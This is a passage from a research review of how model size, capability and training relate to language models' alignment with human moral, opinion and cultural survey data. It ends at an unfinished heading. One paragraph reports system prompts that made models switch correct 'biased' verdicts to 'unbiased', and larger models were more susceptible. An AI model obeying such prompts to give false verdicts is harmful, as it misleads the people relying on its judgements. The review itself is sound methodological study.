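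Larger models were also sometimes further from human judgements than smaller ones. Llama 3.2 had a distance of 1.2 with 1 billion parameters and 1.5 with 3 billion. Refusals can exclude models from such comparisons. In the 2023 study, the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters gave a usable answer about 80% of the time, but the one with 13 billion almost never did, so Takemoto left it out.

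#### A curve that falls slowly

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, covers 75 model configurations with 0.27 to 1,000 billion parameters. A configuration is a model at one setting, for example with extended reasoning switched on. The rank correlation between size and distance was −0.73, and the best-fitting curve was a power law:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

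where S is the number of parameters. Ten times the size multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10), which is 0.79, so the distance falls by about 21%. To halve it, a developer would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many parameters.

The power law has an R² of 0.50, so size accounts for about half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance. A logarithmic curve, where each tenfold increase in size subtracts a fixed amount from the distance, has an R² of 0.47. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second refers to the distance itself and not its logarithm. A straight line has an R² of only 0.16. The data therefore support the claim that gains come from multiplying a model's size, but they don't favour a power law over a logarithmic curve. The two curves lead to different forecasts, because a logarithmic curve eventually reaches zero distance and a power law never does.

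In the simplest of Takemoto's regressions, the predicted distance from human judgements falls from about 1.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters to 1.1 at 10 billion, 0.9 at 100 billion and 0.7 at 1,000 billion. The coin-tossing model is also at about 1.1, so a typical model with fewer than 10 billion parameters agrees with people less than random choice would. Up to about 10 billion parameters, the improvement therefore consists of losing preferences that run against people's.

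Some of those preferences may be misunderstandings. In the 2023 study, PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked it for reasons, its answer was often that fewer people would die, which was false. A model's explanation isn't a reliable record of how it chose, but this one suggests confusion about the scenario more than a belief that smaller groups deserve to live. In the 2024 study, the two smaller Gemma 2 models also favoured smaller groups, while the largest favoured larger ones, as people do. If larger models are simply better at keeping track of who dies, their distance from human judgements will shrink even if their values are no closer to people's.

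#### Controls for family, date and reasoning

Takemoto also fitted regressions that allow each model family its own starting level and slope. The families are DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with all other models in a fifth group. The effect of size remained. In the fullest version, which also controls for release date and extended reasoning, the effect was slightly stronger than without controls, with an exponent of −0.12.

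Release date added no predictive power once the regression included model size. This agrees with the earlier finding that updates don't reliably improve agreement with human judgements, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. The regression also relies on published estimates of the GPT and Claude models' sizes, because their developers don't disclose them.

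Models with extended reasoning were closer to human judgements, mainly when the models were small. The fitted distance is about 30% lower with reasoning at 1 billion parameters, 20% lower at 10 billion and 9% lower at 100 billion. This is compatible with SimBench, where Hu and colleagues found that longer reasoning made little difference, because they tested it only on large commercial models and DeepSeek-V3. The pattern also fits the idea that small models misread the dilemmas, since reasoning could help them work out what happens to whom.

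None of these regressions includes a capability score. The nearest substitute is a yes-or-no variable for extended reasoning. The study shows that size predicts agreement with people across several model families, but it can't establish whether anything besides general capability is responsible.

### Six sizes of one model

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 144 questions from the World Values Survey, with answers from 66 countries and regions. They scored models with the OpinionQA measure, where 1 is a perfect match. Their main comparison includes the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, and they added five smaller versions, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to test the effect of size.

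They report that, over all the countries, alignment rises clearly with size except in the model with 1.5 billion parameters. They give exact scores by size for two countries, from prompts that don't name a country:

| Country | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.719 | 0.757 | 0.761 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| Germany | 0.736 | 0.768 | 0.740 | 0.823 | 0.860 | 0.854 |

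For China, the score rises with every increase in model size. For Germany, it dips at 3 billion parameters, and the largest model scores slightly below the second largest. These reversals are much smaller than the overall rise of 0.11 to 0.12.

The prompt doesn't name a country, but it still doesn't isolate default alignment. It asks for a distribution based on the model's "understanding of how humans may respond", so the model is predicting people in general, a task similar to SimBench's. The prompt also contains five sample answers with arbitrary percentages and an instruction not to follow them. A small model that copied them anyway would lose points for failing to follow instructions.

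When the researchers told the largest Qwen model to answer as a person from China, its score for China rose only from 0.827 to 0.832. It seems to have given much the same estimate whether or not the prompt named the country. The score of GPT-5, the stronger model, rose from 0.835 to 0.895. The two models score almost the same when the prompt names no country, and GPT-5's advantage appears when the task calls for knowledge of a particular country.

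#### An earlier result that points the other way

Liu and colleagues note that their result differs from earlier work, and cite a study by two of the same researchers. Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, showed 12 models scenarios containing a social bias and asked whether each was biased. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios that a model calls unbiased, so lower is better. These are the averages over four datasets:

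| Model | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.4% |

The smallest Qwen model has the best score in its family. But every scenario in the test is biased, so a model that always answered "biased" would have a perfect rate of 0%. Without unbiased scenarios, we can't tell whether a low rate reflects good judgement or a tendency to answer "biased" whatever the scenario. The same weakness let a program that always answers "unsafe" score well on R-Judge.

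The two results don't really conflict, because the models in the World Values Survey study estimate how opinions are distributed, while those in the bias study give a verdict that the researchers mark as right or wrong. The bias study found no steady trend with model size, which is a good reason not to generalise from one kind of agreement with people to another, but weak evidence that larger models are no better at judging bias.

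Liu and Chu also tried two system prompts designed to make models change a correct verdict from "biased" to "unbiased". The more specific prompt succeeded in 0.5% of cases with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 9.6% with the 72-billion-parameter one. This may be because larger models follow instructions better, including bad ones.

### What each comparison holds constant

The Qwen2.5 series gives the cleanest comparison of sizes. Its six models come from one developer and one generation, so differences in training recipe, release date and safety policy are unlikely to explain the trend. But ranking the models by size would probably give the same order as ranking them by capability, in which case no statistical control could separate the effects of the two. Six models from one developer also can't show that the trend holds for other model series.

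SimBench compares model sizes within several families rather than one, which makes the general trend more believable and reveals exceptions such as the Llama base models. Its correlations with capability benchmarks come from a separate analysis of eight models, and Hu and colleagues don't use them to adjust the size trend. An adjustment based on so few models would be of very little use.

The Moral Machine regressions cover the widest range of model sizes and have the most explicit controls, but their 75 configurations are not all independent, since several are versions of one model or the same model with reasoning on and off. All three Moral Machine papers also come from the same researcher's group, so a study by a different team using different dilemmas would be a better check than adding more models to the same panel.

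To separate the effect of size from that of capability, researchers need models in which the two don't rise together, such as a small model with excellent training and a large one with poor training. The Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are a limited example. Their size barely changed, yet their distance from human judgements went from 1.1 to 0.8 and then to 1.6. Something other than size clearly matters a great deal, and a general increase in capability doesn't explain the rise to 1.6.

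### Do large models converge on people or on one another?

Larger models could become more similar to each other without agreeing more with people. In the 2026 Moral Machine study, distances vary less among large models than among small ones, although Takemoto judged this by eye from a graph. He suggests that large models may be moving towards a shared moral profile, or that each may just have become more consistent with itself, but he does not choose between these explanations.

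The narrower spread of distances from human judgements doesn't show whether the models are similar to each other. Two models that are both 0.8 away from human judgements may be identical, or they may deviate in opposite directions and be 1.6 away from each other.

In the World Values Survey study, Liu and colleagues compared the models with each other and found fairly high agreement, which they attribute to similar training data. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese developer, matched survey answers well or poorly in much the same countries as GPT-4. It scored 0.897 for the United States but 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar.

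Two models that predict people accurately must also agree with each other, so agreement between models doesn't by itself mean that they have converged on something other than human opinion. The models can also be expected to fail on the same countries, because some countries are further from the world average, and any model that guessed the average would do badly there. But atypical opinions can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 did worse than Liu and colleagues' baseline, the average human answer, for most countries, especially developing ones such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar.

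Liu and Chu likewise report that models from the same family often gave the same verdicts on bias. High agreement is almost guaranteed here, because two models that each recognise 95% of the biased scenarios can disagree on at most 10% of them.

Better evidence of convergence would be a shared error, where models differ from people in the same direction. The 2024 Moral Machine study contains a good example. People spare pedestrians slightly more often than passengers, with an effect of 0.1. The effect is about 0.5 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 0.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so models from three developers exaggerate the same preference. Many models also exaggerate the preference for humans over pets. Takemoto noticed in 2023 that models made starker choices than people, and suggested that training may reward confident answers.

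Not all large models have these preferences. Claude 3 Opus favoured passengers, with an effect of −0.4, and so did early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The Llama models with 70 billion parameters chose humans over pets about as often as people did. When bin Ahmad and Takemoto plotted all 52 models by their preferences, many commercial models clustered fairly close to people, while Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and the early Flash models were far away. Some large models thus share errors, but a developer's choices seem to affect which errors a model has at least as much as its size does.

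## Cultural alignment after controlling for language ability and other factors

Rystrøm and colleagues ask whether a model that is better at a language also comes closer to the values of the people who speak it. Their regression includes both the model's ability in that language and the stability of its answers, whereas the size comparisons for opinions and moral judgements left out measured capability.

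### Ten imaginary citizens

They compare models with the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study, which covers adults in 92 countries. They picked 35 topics that people can be for or against, such as divorce, the death penalty and the claim that men make better political leaders than women. They represent a country's values as a list of the percentage of people in favour of each topic. The alignment score is the rank correlation between the model's list and the population's. Only the order of the topics counts, so a model that was 10 points too favourable on every topic would still score 1.

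The prompt describes a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic and asks the model to summarise their replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labels each summary as for, against or neither. Rystrøm and colleagues don't ask models directly for their views, partly because models agree too readily and partly because people rarely use chatbots that way.

The prompt never names a country, so its language is the only cue to a culture. This cue is clearest for Danish and Dutch, which are each spoken mainly in one country. A Portuguese prompt could come from Portugal or Brazil, and an English one could come from many countries.

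Models also differ in how much the prompt's language affects their answers. Libovický tested whether alignment was higher when the prompt's language matched the country. The correlation reached 0.37 for EuroLLM, while Qwen's results varied less across languages. A model with a low score in Danish may have learned about Danish values without associating them with the language.

Ten versions of the instruction, five phrasings of each topic and 35 topics give 1,750 possible prompts, and the researchers used 300 of them for each model and language. After they discarded replies in the wrong format or language, between 111 and 299 remained. With 111 replies, each topic has an average of about three replies, or about 32 imaginary citizens, so the percentages are fairly noisy.

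### The regression, term by term

In simplified form, the equation is

alignment = α + β₁ × consistency + β₂ × capability + error

It is a mixed-effects model, in which some terms are fixed numbers and others vary at random between groups. The random term here is α, a separate starting level for each language model, included because measurements of the same model tend to resemble each other.

Consistency is the correlation between a model's stances on the same topics across different wordings. A value of 1 means the stances are perfectly stable, and 0 means they are random. The coefficient on consistency, β₁, is the same for every model and language.

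Capability is a model's average score on three or four public tests in the language concerned. Its coefficient, β₂, differs by developer and language, which gives eight slopes. These are the averages of the published test results:

| Model | English | Danish | Dutch | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 37.0 | 29.5 | 39.6 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.4 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8 | 66.1 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
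| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.8 | 66.6 | 59.7 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.6 | 73.9 | 71.7 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 74.2 | 71.4 | 87.3 |

The tests aren't equivalent across languages. The English set includes school mathematics and programming, so it is close to a measure of general capability. The Danish set includes idioms and finding names in a text, so it is closer to a measure of skill in Danish. Comparisons down a column are therefore more reliable than comparisons along a row.

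### Positive slopes for one family, mixed ones for the other

For Google's Gemma models, the slope is positive and statistically significant in all four languages. OpenAI's models have no such pattern:

| Language | Slope for OpenAI models | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Portuguese | 0.089 | 0.10 |
| Danish | 0.009 | 0.89 |
| Dutch | −0.19 | 0.004 |

Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that better multilingual ability doesn't automatically improve cultural alignment. They call consistency the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62 and a p-value far below 0.001.

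The effects of capability look small if the equation uses test averages on a scale from 0 to 1. English capability rises by 0.28 between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which predicts a gain in alignment of 0.28 × 0.11, or about 0.03. An increase in consistency of 0.05 would predict the same gain. The English and Portuguese slopes are nearly equal, so the fact that only one passes the usual test of significance is weak evidence of a real difference between them.

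No model does well in absolute terms. The highest alignment scores are around 0.4, whereas the values of most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95. One country's survey results therefore usually match another country's better than any of the six models did.

The researchers also found that in Dutch, five of the six models are closer to American values than to local ones, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese. More capable versions were less biased towards the United States in some cases, such as Gemma in Dutch, but not in general. The bias hasn't clearly disappeared in newer models either. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with a different survey and found that most favoured the United States when the prompt named no culture.

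### Three models per slope

Each slope depends on three models from one developer, and repeated runs don't add new capability values. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o score almost the same in English, Danish and Dutch, so in those languages the slope mostly compares GPT-3.5 Turbo with the other two. The regression allows for differences between models, but not for a model being unusually good or bad in a particular language. With so few models, the p-values are probably too small.

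Another weakness of the equation as printed is that it has a separate starting level for each model but not for each language. A slope can then reflect how high alignment is in a language instead of how it changes with capability. Suppose the shared starting level is 0.25, and a developer's models have a Dutch alignment of 0.10 at a capability of 0.6 and 0.14 at a capability of 0.8. Alignment rises with capability, but the best-fitting slope is −0.18 because the line has to start from 0.25.

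Something like this may have happened with the real Dutch result. In the unadjusted scores, Rystrøm and colleagues report a notable improvement in Dutch for GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with a clearly negative slope. The same caution applies to the positive slopes. Gemma's English slope is significant, but its unadjusted scores for most English-speaking countries stagnate or fall between the 9B and 27B models. Its unadjusted Portuguese scores, however, rise with every increase in model size.

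The study gives good reason to doubt that cultural alignment always improves with language ability, but much weaker support for the claim that better Dutch makes OpenAI's models less aligned with Dutch values.

### Why consistency predicts alignment

An unstable set of answers can't correlate strongly with anything, so some link between consistency and alignment is bound to appear. If the population's percentages are free of noise, the classical formula is

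observed correlation = underlying correlation × √consistency

Suppose a model's underlying stances correlate with a population's at 0.6. With a consistency of 0.25, the observed alignment would be 0.6 × √0.25 = 0.30, and with a consistency of 0.64 it would be 0.6 × √0.64 = 0.48, even though the model's values are the same in both cases. A gain of 0.18 over a consistency range of 0.39 is a slope of 0.46, not far from the 0.62 in the regression. Much of the "dominant" effect of consistency could therefore come from arithmetic rather than culture.

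Rystrøm and colleagues control for consistency because an apparent gain in alignment may just be a reduction in noise. This is the right choice for testing whether a model's underlying leanings move closer to a population's, but not for testing whether a Dane who switches to a more capable model will get answers closer to Danish opinion. If capability makes answers more consistent, that consistency is part of the improvement, and controlling for it is the over-control problem described earlier.

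It therefore matters how much consistency comes from capability, and the evidence is mixed. In the regression study, models are most consistent in English, the language that dominates their training. In the earlier experiments on predicting survey respondents, larger models also gave much steadier answers when they had to choose one option. But GPT-4o, the most capable model in Portuguese, has about the same Portuguese alignment as GPT-3.5 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo does much better than both. The researchers note a similar pattern for consistency.

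Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, offer further evidence against a simple link. They put ten survey questions to 12 models, with 30 variations of the instructions and ten random repeats. They then divided each model's noise by the spread between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

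A ratio above 1 means that a model's own noise is larger than the differences the survey is supposed to detect. The ratio exceeded 1 in 42% of the valid combinations of model and question. The median was 1.14 for GPT-4o but 0.00 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. For Qwen2.5, it was 1.54 with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.00 with 3 billion and 0.25 with 7 billion. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest, without direct evidence, that GPT-4o may merely phrase its answers in more varied ways, which their software could wrongly record as changes of opinion.

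A stable model isn't necessarily close to any population. The researchers place models on a map of national values, whose vertical axis runs from traditional to secular. The very stable 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 3.96 on that axis, while the average for all the models they could place is 0.59. Position on the map has no consistent relationship with size across the three Qwen models.

### Stronger consensus in larger models

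A model can also be too consistent. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, study this with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that treats a survey as an exam without an answer key. They correlate every respondent's answers with every other respondent's and extract the first principal component of the resulting matrix. The share of variation this component explains measures how strongly the group agrees. The group's consensus answer gives the most weight to the most typical respondents.

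The researchers did this for people in ten countries and for ten models that answered as people from those countries, with six versions of the prompt. For five countries with little ethnic diversity, such as Japan and Greece, three of the 12 topics came out as follows:

| Topic | Models' consensus answers that match people's | Strength of models' consensus minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | +0.12 |
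| Science and technology | 48% | +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | −0.31 |

On corruption, the models' answers mostly match the consensus among people but vary less than people's answers do. On science and technology, the models' answers also vary too little, and they usually converge on a different answer from people's. On happiness and well-being, the models' answers don't reproduce the consensus among people.

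When Pothugunta and Lalor analysed the models separately, the seven larger ones generally had a stronger consensus than the three smaller ones. Each model supplied only its answers to the six prompts, so "consensus" is close to self-consistency, and the result suggests that consistency grows with size. But the comparison was descriptive, with no statistical test, and at least two of the three smaller models are also rather old.

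A stronger consensus would bring the models closer to people on happiness but take them further away on science, where the models already agree too much. A regression that gives consistency a single positive coefficient can't represent a best level somewhere in the middle.

### A capability threshold

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest a threshold to explain why Gemma and OpenAI models differ. Better language ability helps a weak model because the model learns more about a culture and follows the prompt more accurately. Above some level, these factors no longer limit its cultural alignment, and other influences matter more. One may be the later training in which developers shape a model's behaviour, often with English material and American raters.

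The idea is plausible, but it can't be tested with these six models because the capability ranges of the two families hardly overlap. In Danish, the best Gemma model scores 66.1 and the weakest OpenAI model 66.6. The gap is wider in Portuguese. The models above a capability threshold are therefore almost the same as the models made by OpenAI, so a difference between the two companies' methods could produce the same result.

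The English slope also fits the hypothesis poorly. OpenAI's two stronger models have their highest test scores in English, so a threshold should matter most there and the English slope should be the flattest of the four. Instead, it is the only clearly positive one. The threshold might differ between languages, or later training might favour English speakers, but adding these assumptions makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

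The researchers propose testing for a threshold with the Qwen2.5 family. The World Values Survey study of six Qwen sizes comes close to this test. Its scores for Germany and China rose little or not at all between the two largest models, which would fit a threshold. But the study largely tests knowledge of people's opinions, and any score with a maximum of 1 tends to level off eventually.

### Size, web content and national wealth

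Other studies relate cultural alignment to model size and to features of the countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer a 24-question survey as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. This tests the models' ability to simulate people. The survey scores each country on six dimensions, such as individualism.

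The models tended to give every country similar, middling values, which makes countries near the average look well matched by accident. The researchers therefore use a deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = country's distance from the world average / model's distance from the country

If a country is 20 points from the world average and the model is off by 10, the ratio is 2. A program that always gave the world average would be off by 20 and get a ratio of 1. The ratio is 1.99 for the United States but below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries, including China at 0.87 and Bangladesh at 0.59, so for most countries the world average would have been more accurate than the models' answers.

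Larger models did somewhat better, and the relationship is roughly log-linear. But the best model, GLM-4, has only 9 billion parameters, and the sizes of several closed models are guesses, so the trend is weak evidence.

Sukiennik and colleagues find much stronger correlations with countries' share of web content and their GDP. The United States accounts for much of this. Its deviation ratio is more than seven standard deviations above the mean of the other 19 countries. If the United States were equally extreme in web content, and the other countries showed no relationship, the correlation would still be about 0.74. The study also measures web content by language, so English pages written in London or Lagos count toward the United States' share.

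Other studies suggest a weaker link. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports more accurate predictions for richer countries and those with more internet use. National income accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model, and internet use for 8% to 24%. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), the number of people who speak a language had practically no correlation with how far models' moral choices differed from people's (−0.07 to 0.09 across 19 models). However, the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of training text, since some widely spoken languages have little presence on the web.

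Web content and GDP are possible explanations for why one model matches some countries better than others, while model size and capability are possible explanations for why some models match a given country better than others. A strong effect of GDP therefore would not show whether capability matters.

### Recent models and European respondents

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten recent commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The prompts didn't describe a respondent, so the scores measure the models' default alignment. A person's country alone accounted for between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how well a model matched that person. The models matched respondents in Sweden best and those in Bulgaria worst. They also matched wealthier and better-educated people better, but reweighting the countries to have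 populations of similar makeup hardly reduced the national differences.

The study has no measure of capability, but it includes successive versions of three models:

| Earlier version | Score | Later version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | GPT-5.5 | 0.581 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 | DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 |

Only the Claude model improved, perhaps partly because Opus 4.7 tends to choose the middle of the scale. Mistral Large, which had the second-highest score, does too. The score for each question is 1 minus the distance between two answers divided by the number of options. On a five-point scale, a model that always picks the middle can't score below 0.6 on a question, because it is never more than two steps from anyone's answer, while a model that picks one end can score as low as 0.2. Three pairs of models are too few to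 rule out an effect of capability, but they show no sign that newer models are coming closer to European opinion.

### Knowing a culture and sharing its values

The threshold hypothesis assumes that knowledge of a culture helps a model match that culture's values, up to a point. But a model can correctly state what Danes eat at Christmas without giving typically Danish answers about divorce. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) distinguishes values from factual knowledge about a culture on the grounds that only values guide and justify behaviour.

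In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) test cultural knowledge. They ask seven models for short texts in 13 languages, for example about a person from Spain having dinner. Software picks out the dishes, books or clothes in each text and looks them up in Wikidata, a public database. One score is the share of these items that come from the country in the prompt. A text about paella would score well without containing any information about how Spaniards view abortion or the army. Scores like this should depend heavily on a model's training data, so we expect them to rise with capability more reliably than default alignment does.

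Models do seem to contain some knowledge of how values differ between countries. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how similar 43 countries are in three models' internal representations with how similar they are in the World Values Survey. Over 903 pairs of countries, the correlation was 0.34 for a Llama model, 0.28 for a Gemma model and 0.52 for a Qwen model. Geographical distance alone gave 0.25. This evidence is modest, and a model that contains such knowledge won't necessarily use it when a prompt merely happens to be in Danish.

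General knowledge and expressed values also seem only loosely related in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024), which compares six models. Pairs of models with very different values often had very different scores on the knowledge test MMLU. But pairs with similar MMLU scores didn't necessarily have similar values, so capability can't be the only thing that determines a model's values.

### The missing partial correlation

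Rystrøm and colleagues control for ability in one language at a time. A more direct test would score a set of models on general capability and on default cultural alignment in two different surveys. If the models' ranks on the two surveys still agreed after controlling for capability, cultural alignment would be a property separate from capability. Otherwise, capability could explain the original agreement.

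Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that computes such a partial correlation for either cultural or opinion alignment. The searches didn't cover the wider web, so such a study may exist.

Researchers have made similar calculations for other properties. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares the rankings of 15 models on tests of persuasion. Controlling for capability lowered the average correlation between eight of the tests from 0.252 to 0.152, but some pairs changed much more. The correlation between one pair fell from 0.56 to −0.01, so their agreement came almost entirely from capability. Another pair rose from −0.11 to 0.39, because differences in capability had obscured what the tests had in common. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) finds that, on two interactive tasks, 39% of the variation in alignment between models is independent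 of capability. Neither result concerns cultural values, but both suggest that one can't predict how controlling for capability would affect measures of cultural alignment.

The calculation would need many more models than the regression studies used, because even 26 models leave a wide margin of error. The models would also have to answer the same survey under the same prompt, with answers stable enough to rank.

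## Experiments that change opinion or cultural alignment at fixed model size

Comparisons across models can't easily separate alignment from scale, because training data, developer and safety work usually change along with size. Experiments on a single model avoid this problem. If a model's agreement with a population changes while its size and pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) stay the same, scale can't have caused the change, so the score must depend partly on something else.

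Experiments at fixed model size are the most direct test available of whether alignment scores can change independently of capability. They don't rule out capability as the explanation, because further training can also make a model more or less capable. Suppose training on survey answers raises a model's alignment score from 0.70 to 0.80. If its MMLU score stays at 60%, the gain is probably separate from general capability. If MMLU rises to 68%, the model may just have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. A fall to 55% would be the strongest evidence that the gain is separate, since capability would have declined while alignment improved.

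MMLU scores can change a lot even when model size is fixed. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct several kinds of cultural training. Its MMLU score fell from 45.4 to 19.6 after training on NormAd alone, a collection of everyday social norms, but rose from 45.4 to 52.6 after training on a mixture of NormAd, World Values Survey answers and Wikipedia articles. The researchers think training on NormAd alone probably made the model worse at following instructions, which is more plausible than the model forgetting half of what it knew.

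### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Instruction tuning turns a base model into a chat model, so the two versions have the same size and pretraining. Hu and colleagues compared 13 such pairs on SimBench, their test of how well models predict people's answers. On questions where people mostly agree, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as people's answers became more divided, and it disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a two-option question. On the most divided questions, the tuned models did worse than their base versions.

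The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.94. The plotted points are averages over questions with similar entropy, so the correlation across individual questions would be weaker.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by what each kind of training rewards. Pretraining minimises

Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the real distribution of text and q is the model's. This sum becomes enormous if the model gives almost no probability to something people often write. Training on human feedback minimises a divergence in the opposite direction:

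Σ q log(q/s)

where s is the distribution of preferred answers. An answer that the model never gives adds nothing to the second sum. If raters are evenly split between two answers, a model that always gives one of them has a divergence of only 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the second formula, but an infinite one by the first. Feedback therefore lets a model drop minority answers cheaply.

There is a less flattering explanation for the base models' success on divided questions, which is that they may simply spread their answers evenly. Suppose a dataset has two questions, on which people split 55–45 and 95–5. SimBench would score two invented models like this:

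| Model's answer to both questions | Divided question | Near-consensus question |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 80 | −80 |
| 80–20 | 0 | 40 |

The first model contains no information about people, yet it does 80 points better on the divided question. Real base models behaved somewhat like this on the census questions. The loss on divided questions is therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning destroys knowledge of how opinions vary.

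Hu and colleagues also split the average effect of tuning into two parts. Tuned models lose 1.74 points because they spread their answers less, and gain 6.46 points from other changes, probably from following instructions better. If so, most of the benefit comes from greater capability. Some of the 6.46 points may also come from asking tuned models for percentages instead of reading their letter probabilities, a switch that more than halved GPT-4's error in the experiment by Meister and colleagues.

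Even so, later training has a large effect. Instruction tuning raises the SimBench score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 1.2 to 16.6, while moving from that chat model to the 405-billion-parameter one adds another 12 points. Centaur, a version of the same 70-billion-parameter base model trained on psychology experiments, scores 8.5. Tuning can also lower scores. In OLMo 2, an open model series, the base versions score higher than the tuned ones at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the tuned version scores higher only at 32 billion.

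#### Whose opinions does feedback training favour?

SimBench asks models to predict other people. Santurkar and colleagues measured default alignment and found that OpenAI's models trained on human feedback matched the American public less well than its base models did. These are the scores of one base model and one later model for different groups:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) | Change |
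|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The later model matches every group in the table less well than the base model does, and the match fell most for conservatives and people on low incomes. People often summarise this result as a shift towards liberal, wealthy and educated Americans, but the model moved away from liberals and the wealthy too, by a smaller amount.

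Part of the overall fall comes from the scoring, which penalises text-davinci-003 for usually putting nearly all its probability on one option. The scoring less easily explains the new gap between groups. The base model matched liberals and the very conservative almost equally well, while the later model matches liberals better by 0.06. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resemble the most common opinions of liberals and moderates but don't reflect the disagreement within each group. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

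They note that the favoured groups resemble the workers who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model. Those workers were mostly young and often had a college degree, and almost none were 65 or older. OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for its commercial models, so the raters' demographics are only a plausible explanation. The developers' descriptions are also too incomplete to establish that the two models differ only in feedback training.

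The effect also depends on the developer. AI21 Labs's j1-grande scored 0.810 for moderates, and its version trained on feedback scored 0.804. If feedback training changed opinions only by making models more capable, we would expect its effects to be more similar at the two companies, and we would not expect alignment to fall at OpenAI.

### Naming a country in the prompt

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so its size and training stay the same. Luther and Brown used prompts to test eight models on a survey that scores countries on six cultural dimensions. They told each model to answer as an average person, and then as an average person from China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. They collected 50 completed surveys for each version of the prompt.

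The distance from a country is the sum of the gaps on the six dimensions. A model that was 10 points off on every dimension for all six countries would have a total distance of 360. The actual totals were much larger:

| Model | No country named | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1,234 | 931 | −24.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1,037 | 792 | −23.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1,174 | 1,006 | −14.3% |
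| DeepSeek V3 | 1,215 | 1,050 | −13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,011 | 896 | −11.3% |
| GPT-4 | 710 | 668 | −5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,015 | 978 | −3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 699 | 962 | +37.6% |

These percentages are relative to the distance before prompting. Luther and Brown divide by the distance after prompting, which makes the improvements look larger (30.87% for DeepSeek V3.1) and Llama's deterioration look smaller (27.33%).

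Naming the country in the prompt reduced the overall distance for seven of the eight models, but not for every country. Summed over the models, the distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States. It rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. The United States had the smallest total distance both before and after prompting. All eight models were closer to Americans than to the French when told to answer as a French person.

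Telling a model to be from a particular country can also produce a caricature. DeepSeek V3.1 was 52 points from the United States when the prompt named no country and 98 points away when it was told to be American. It was closer to the United States, at 60 points, when it was told to be French.

#### Does the shift depend on capability?

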